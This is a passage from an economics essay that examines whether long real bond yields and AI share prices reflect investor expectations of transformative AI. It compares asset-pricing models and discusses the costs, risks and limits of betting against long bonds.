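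One reason most of the gain from growth goes to investors who take risk is the assumption that growth arrives in rare, huge jumps. A 4% annual chance of consumption nearly doubling adds 3.7 points to average growth. If that extra growth were steady and certain, the safe rate would rise by 3.7 points. But with risk aversion at 3, people value the chance of a jump only as much as a certain 1.5 points of extra growth. They also save in case the jump never comes, which takes almost another point off the safe rate.

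The other assumption, which matters just as much, is that risk aversion can be 3 while θ stays at 1. This model separates the two, as does the disaster model that Gabaix recommends. In the standard model behind the yield argument, they are the same number. If that number were 3, the same jumps would raise the safe rate by 3.5 points, nearly seven times as much as in this model. Economists have good reasons for separating risk aversion from θ, but the data do not establish these particular values.

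Bigger jumps would not change the result. If consumption rose by the full factor of 2.7 with each jump, the safe rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points and the equity premium by about 6. Bondholders would hardly benefit, because the extra growth would be concentrated in rare good years.

The chance of a jump matters a great deal, however, and the table uses the 4% that applies after 2030. If AI's share of the economy is 8% and the chance is 50%, as Wachter and Wachter assume for the next two jumps, their formula raises the one-year rate by about 2.5 points, because a likely, moderate gain affects rates much as ordinary growth does. The effect lasts only two years, so it would add less than 0.2 points to a 30-year yield. By the paper's estimate, safer government finances could offset 20 to 40 basis points of any rise in Treasury yields.

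So the model can reconcile high expectations for AI with a 30-year real yield of about 3% by combining high growth with high risk. But it does not explain why the market as a whole is expensive. With θ at 1, the price of a claim on all future consumption is 49.5 times current consumption with or without AI, just as the middle column of the earlier table stays constant.

### AI shares as insurance

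Chen's model offers a possible reason. Investors buy AI shares as insurance against a sudden advance in AI, which leaves the typical investor a quarter poorer. With θ at 4, an extra dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to the investor after the advance as before it. The advance more than triples AI companies' dividends but raises other companies' dividends by only a fifth. Investors will therefore pay extra for AI shares, because the dividends rise so much when investors need the money.

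A safe bond also acts as insurance, so the last column of the table below applies Chen's rule for pricing shares to the safe rate. The table leaves out extinction.

| Annual chance of the event | AI shares, price / dividend | Other shares, price / dividend | Change in safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | −0.2 points |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | −1.2 points |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | −2.4 points |

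As investors become more afraid of being left behind, AI shares, other shares and bonds all become more expensive, so this fear would produce high AI share prices alongside low bond yields. A risk of extinction weakens the effect, because AI shares are useless as insurance if everyone dies. If these events had a 1% annual chance and a fifth of them killed everyone, AI shares would sell for 20.5 times dividends instead of 26.5. But the safe rate would still fall unless about two-thirds of the events were fatal.

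The model's predictions are more believable in direction than in size. Without any AI risk, Chen's assumptions imply a safe rate of nearly 13%, which no American Treasury investor has ever been able to count on after inflation. The model also values the overall stock market at a far lower multiple of dividends than the S&P 500's 94. Chen compares the model with the technology-heavy Nasdaq, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but admits that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference.

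Nvidia's valuation does not fit well with the idea that investors bought its shares as insurance. If fear had driven up the price, the shares should have become more expensive relative to expected profits. But Bloomberg described Nvidia's valuation in October as near a multi-year low, even though the share price was at a record. The company had become more valuable mostly because it was earning more.

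Chen's model and that of Wachter and Wachter imply different average returns on AI shares because they differ on whether an AI boom makes the typical investor richer. If it does, AI shares pay out when investors already have plenty of money, so investors will hold them only for a high average return. If the boom makes the typical investor poorer, investors will accept a low average return.

### Which explanation fits

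Investors may also simply be wrong in one of the two markets. The table compares the predictions, with two rows for that possibility.

| Explanation | Long real yields | AI shares | Average return on AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest growth, large shift in profits | Slightly higher | Rise compared with the shares of companies that lose business | Normal |
| High growth, high risk | Slightly higher | Rise or fall, depending on θ | High, but earned mostly in rare booms |
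| Insurance against AI | Lower | Expensive compared with expected profits | Low unless the feared event happens |
| Shares overpriced | Higher during the building boom, lower after it | Fall when profits disappoint | Poor |
| Bonds overpriced | Too low now, much higher later | Rise or fall when yields adjust, depending on θ | Uncertain |

A shift in profits is the explanation that needs the fewest special assumptions. It accounts for both the one-day fall in Alphabet's shares and Nvidia's record, since the same technology can create one company's profits and threaten another's. Wachter and Wachter calculate that it is also compatible with the present scale of data centers. It requires investors to expect only the 2.5% growth that most economists forecast.

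High growth with high risk is harder to test. Equity premiums are not directly observable, and in this model they rise substantially only once AI makes up much of the economy. When AI's share is between 8% and 39%, the range expected for 2030, the premium rises by 0.03 to 0.6 percentage points with risk aversion at 3, which is too little to detect in share prices. The safe rate rises by 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points at the same stage, which is also small compared with the effects of inflation and government borrowing. This explanation therefore remains viable mainly because current prices could hardly refute it.

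The evidence for the insurance explanation is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found that long yields fell around the release of new AI models, as the explanation predicts, but Nvidia's shares did not rise unusually then. In 2026 Nvidia's shares reached a record while yields were rising, and Chinn (2026) shows in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in the 10-year yield between late February and late September was in real rates. Demand for insurance could still have been growing if deficits and monetary policy pushed yields up by more than this demand pulled them down. A better test would be a credible government promise to compensate people who lose their livelihoods to AI. In Chen's model, such a promise makes AI shares less valuable because people need less insurance, and it should raise bond yields for the same reason. If investors were only betting on profits, AI shares would have little reason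 to fall unless the companies had to pay for the compensation.

Mispricing is hardest to judge from price levels, because an overpriced share and a correctly priced share in a very profitable company look the same until the profits arrive. A crash in AI shares would not necessarily show that bond investors had been right about AGI, because in Caballero's account, equipment that companies built while they were too optimistic can still move the economy to a richer state.

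One commenter on the LessWrong copy suggested that shares should be priced more accurately than bonds, because fund managers earn bonuses for picking the right chipmaker, while nobody pays analysts to work out whether the chance that the world will end is 1% or 10%. This is a reasonable guess about where investors have put their effort. It would make high AI share prices better evidence about AI companies' profits and low bond yields worse evidence about the chance that the world will end.

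## Whether investors who expect transformative AI can profit by betting against long bonds

Low bond yields are good evidence about AI only if investors would push them up when they were too low. Suppose the 30-year real yield is 3% and should be 6%. Investors who know this can bet against long bonds, and if they sell enough, bond prices fall until the yield reaches 6%. But investors who expect AI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, may have little reason to bet because they would have little use for the winnings.

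### How to bet on higher real yields

The simplest bet is a short sale. A trader borrows a long TIPS, sells it, and later buys it back to return to the lender. If real yields have risen, the bond is cheaper and the trader keeps the difference. Chow and colleagues suggested doing this with LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund that holds long TIPS. They also listed funds that bet against ordinary long Treasuries, including TTT, which triples the bet. Those funds also gain when expected inflation rises, so they are a less precise bet on real rates.

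Large investors can bet against long bonds with interest rate swaps, in which they pay a fixed rate for thirty years and receive whatever short-term rates turn out to be. To remove the effect of inflation, they add a second swap, in which they pay actual inflation and receive a fixed rate. Together, the two swaps gain value when long real rates rise.

Households can make a similar bet by taking out a long fixed-rate mortgage. In one respect it is a better bet, because most American borrowers can refinance if rates fall, while a short seller has to bear the loss.

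Long bond prices are very sensitive to yields. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity, rises by one percentage point, its price falls by 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. If the yield falls by one point, the price rises by 35%, so a short seller loses more when the yield falls than they gain when it rises by the same amount.

Holding the position also costs money, because the trader owes the lender the bond's return and earns only a short-term rate on the cash from the sale. On 15 October 2026 the 30-year Treasury yielded 5.43% and the two-year 4.77%, according to Yardeni, so the difference would cost the trader roughly 0.7% a year. The lender usually charges a fee as well. Professional investors can normally borrow Treasuries cheaply, but one reader of the original post found a broker charging between 4% and 6.44% a year to lend shares in LTPZ.

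The table shows the profit or loss, in today's prices, from short-selling $100 of a 30-year zero-coupon TIPS at a real yield of 3.28% and closing the position after ten years. Cash earns 0.7 percentage points less than the bond, and the yield changes only at the end. In the last row, investors realize in year ten that a long boom is starting, with 30% growth and θ at 1.

| Real yield after ten years | Profit with no fee | Profit with a 4% annual fee |
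|---|---|---|
| 2.28% | −$40 | −$94 |
| 3.28% | −$9 | −$63 |
| 4.28% | $16 | −$38 |
| 31% | $129 | $75 |

With the 4% fee, the trader makes money only if a one-point rise in the yield comes within about five years, compared with almost eighteen years without the fee.

Many traders could not wait that long, because brokers demand collateral and close the position if it runs low. Someone who puts up $100 to short $300 of these bonds loses all of it if the yield falls by just under one percentage point. The yield on the 30-year Treasury fell by 0.185 percentage points in the six trading days to 23 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon Treasury fell by as much, a trader who had shorted three times their collateral lost 17% of it.

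### A payoff that may come too late

In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, Jakob (2023) argued that well-informed investors would not bet against long bonds even if they knew that transformative AI was near. A machine that paid out $100 the day after AI arrived would find no buyers the day before, because its owner would soon be either dead or so rich that $100 hardly mattered. Nobody would therefore buy it a year earlier to resell, and so on back to the present. A short position that pays only when AI arrives is worthless for the same reason. An investor who expects transformative AI soon would do better to spend the money now.

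Yields could rise before AI arrives, which would give the trader time to spend the profit. Jakob accepts this, but thinks yields would rise early only if tens of millions of people started saving less. The trader would then be betting on when ordinary savers change their minds, and yields would roughly reflect the views of the upper middle class in America and Europe.

Trevor Chow (tmychow) had already replied to a version of this objection in the comments on the original post. Chow wrote that every trade depends on the price eventually moving towards its correct value, so the claim that nobody should count on this "proves too much". Chow asked critics to explain why this case was different.

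A trader who correctly expects AI to kill everyone without warning cannot profit by betting against long bonds, because nothing ever happens that makes other investors pay. By contrast, someone who shorts the shares of a fraudulent company gets paid when the company goes bankrupt, even if no other investor ever reads its accounts.

In a boom, by contrast, the bet would pay off while money was still useful. After a year of 30% growth, with θ at 1, an extra dollar is worth 77% as much as before. But long bonds would lose almost all their value as soon as investors saw that the boom was real and likely to last. The trader in the last row of the table would make $129, worth about $99 to them even if they spent it a year later. If yields would otherwise stay the same, the bet is worth making for anyone who thinks the chance of a boom is above about 9%. With the 4% fee, the chance has to be above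 50%.

The objection is strong if AI causes sudden extinction but weak if it causes a boom that takes years. Jakob partly agrees, explaining in an edit that the post assumes money would lose its value only because the original argument makes that assumption, and that many investors expect savings to keep some value. Savings might even become more valuable. In Maresca's 2025 model, households competing for AI labor want to borrow to buy capital, and borrowing at a fixed rate is a bet against bonds.

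### When other investors would have to change their minds

A trader who expects extinction can profit only if other investors become afraid early enough for the trader to spend the money. This could happen if AI caused a series of worsening disasters over several years, but not if most people were still arguing about the danger a month before extinction.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but they define it too narrowly, as a case in which humanity dies "overnight", before markets can correct. AI could take two years to become deadly and the bet would still fail if investors disagreed about the outcome until the last few weeks. People seldom agree on what will happen in two years, even when the evidence is good.

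Professional traders who expect AI to cause human extinction have a further reason not to bet against long bonds. They would not live to collect a bonus if they were right, and if they were wrong, they would have lost their clients' money on a strange theory and might lose their jobs. The traders most worried about AI may also quit to spend time with their families or to work on AI safety, and then their views no longer affect bond prices.

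Borrowing avoids the timing problem because the borrower can spend the money at once. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon borrow to pay for AI safety research now. This works even if yields never rise, but few people can do it on a large scale. Lenders rarely make unsecured loans due in fifteen years, since many people who want them would not repay. A borrower who is wrong about AI also still owes the debt.

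For the bet to profit, other investors would also have to respond to AI progress by pushing long yields up. Andrews and Farboodi found that long yields tended to fall around the releases that brought AGI forecasts closer, so a short seller would have lost money on good AI news. Across all 30 releases, yields at some maturities fell by more than 10 basis points on average. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond fell by 10 basis points, its price would rise by 3%, and a trader with a short position worth three times their collateral would lose 9% of that collateral.

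This could change as investors became more confident in transformative AI. Safer public finances can lower yields by only a few percentage points, but 30% growth could raise them by much more. Yields might therefore fall while investors expected modest gains from AI, then rise sharply once they expected explosive growth. A trader betting against long bonds would have to withstand losses during the fall to profit from the rise. Waiting for yields to start rising would avoid those losses, but if everyone who expects transformative AI waits, nobody corrects the price in the meantime.

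### Why believers may not be able to move yields

Economists call the obstacles that stop informed traders from correcting a price "limits to arbitrage." They include the cost of holding a position, the risk of a forced sale, and the size of the market.

Chow and colleagues estimated that easily $1 trillion was at stake in US Treasuries alone. They started from the roughly $17 trillion of Treasuries in private hands at the time. A one-point rise in yields lowered the value of these bonds by about 4% on average, so a three-point rise would lower it by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years left accounted for 55% of this sensitivity, so the loss would be a little over $1 trillion if only long yields rose.

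That $1 trillion is what all the holders together would lose. Investors who expect transformative AI would gain only on the bonds they had sold short, and they need a buyer for each of those. By the same figures, a one-point rise in long yields would cost private holders about $370 billion. A fund with $10 billion of its own money that shorted $30 billion of 30-year zero-coupon bonds would gain about $8 billion from that rise. The bet would be very large for the fund, but the gain would equal only about 2% of the holders' losses. If other investors saw no reason for yields to rise, they could easily buy what the fund sold.

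Bond prices can also fall without much trading if news convinces everyone at once that bonds are worth less, because buyers lower their bids. A small minority of believers cannot move prices this way, because it requires agreement. In the years before the financial crisis of 2008, a few investors recognized that American mortgage bonds were overpriced and made fortunes by betting against them. Their bets did not correct the prices, which stayed too high until homeowners stopped paying their mortgages.

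Spending more would have even less effect. Jakob puts the world's annual saving at between a quarter and a third of its GDP. That saving is at least $25 trillion, so if a million believers each spent an extra $20,000 a year, it would fall by less than 0.1%.

Many of the largest bondholders have little freedom to act on a view about AI. A pension fund must provide for payments after 2045 even if its managers think the world might end before then, and regulations require banks to hold safe assets. Even trading firms may be unsuited to the bet. One commenter on the original post said that Jane Street, where many staff read about AI risk, does not make multi-year bets on interest rates. An employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

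Governments can also intervene in the bond market in ways that hurt short sellers. In August 2026 the US Treasury was reportedly considering a larger intervention (Axios, *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition*, 2026). If an AI boom sent borrowing costs above 10%, the government would be under much more pressure to hold yields down, and a short seller might be right about growth and still not profit.

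### The record since January 2023

Anyone who followed the original advice has probably made money. The 30-year real yield rose from an average of 1.42% in January 2023 to 3.28% on 2 December 2026. If the yield on a 30-year zero-coupon TIPS rose by the same amount, the bond's price fell by about 35% after inflation, despite almost four years of accrued interest. A short seller who paid a fee of 4% a year would have lost roughly 13 percentage points of the resulting gain, leaving about 22 before any interest on their cash.

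Returns from shorting long bonds depended heavily on timing. According to Morningstar, the 30-year Treasury yield rose from 4.632% on 27 February 2026 to 5.664% on 5 October. An investor who shorted zero-coupon bonds for that whole period would have gained about 27%. One who started in October would have lost about 12% by 23 November, or 35% with triple exposure.

This record is weak evidence on whether the theory behind the trade is right, because most of the gain probably had nothing to do with AGI. The News International reported that ING's strategists attributed only about a fifth of the recent rise in long yields to AI, and Brooks blames budget deficits. Halperin, who helped propose the trade, said on the Mercatus Center podcast that the rise in long rates since the pandemic was probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

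A trader also could not tell from a few weeks' profits that investors were starting to expect AGI. The 10-year real yield rose by 0.29 percentage points between 6 and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That is almost as much as a 10% chance of the boom added to the 30-year yield in the earlier example. The position could also lose money on bad news about AI, as on 15 October, when the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 10 basis points.

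AI shares were a far better bet than shorting bonds. Nvidia's market value rose about fifteenfold, while the bond short gained about a third. One commenter on Jakob's post, who knew many investors who expected AGI soon, said they were buying AI shares and taking out cheap 30-year mortgages instead of trading interest rates. That makes sense for them, but it means the people who have thought most about AGI have had little influence on bond yields. Some might still want a small bond short as a hedge, because it would gain if rising rates eventually pulled down AI shares.

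### How closely bond investors have looked at AGI

At least a few people have considered shorting long bonds. Chow and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly about being short 30-year government bonds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom they thank for comments on their post, later discussed launching an "AGI hedge fund" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It is hard to know how such funds bet on yields, because the quarterly holdings reports of large American investment managers cover mainly listed shares and leave out short positions in Treasuries.

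The market for very long-dated bets was thin when the post appeared. One reader spent nearly two months trying to sell a futures contract on the short-term interest rate of December 2032, gradually lowering the asking price, but found no buyer. The reader eventually traded contracts for September 2029. Trading in an obscure futures contract is weak evidence about the huge market for long Treasuries, but the episode suggests that few investors were paying close attention to the years when AGI might affect interest rates.

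Bond investors have paid much more attention to AI since then. PIMCO, one of the largest bond managers, has argued that AI may be good for bonds over the medium term, even if growth eventually rises, because worried households would save more and investors would expect healthier public finances. This careful argument gives investors who are optimistic about AI a reason to buy bonds. But like most of the analysis by ING and Brooks, it concerns productivity, borrowing and deficits, and investors can study these closely without considering whether growth might reach 30%.

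A fall in share prices in February 2026 can be read as evidence for or against investors' foresight. It came at about the same time as a widely shared essay by Citrini, which imagined a world in 2028 where AI had replaced office workers and consumer spending had collapsed. On the Mercatus Center podcast, Halperin took the episode as a remarkable sign of how far ahead investors look. But if the essay did cause the fall, many investors had probably not thought through that future before, since the essay was a story whose arguments were already public.

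Low yields therefore reflect investors' considered judgment mainly about an early, obvious boom. Hedge funds follow AI closely enough to own Nvidia, and they can short Treasuries cheaply. If many of them were confident that growth would explode within a few years and push up yields, they would have good reason to bet heavily on it. Yields of around 3% suggest that few are. Most bondholders have probably not formed a view on a modest chance of a boom in the 2040s, and those who have would gain little by acting on it. Even investors who had studied the risk of sudden extinction and were sure of their conclusion could not profit by trading bonds on it.
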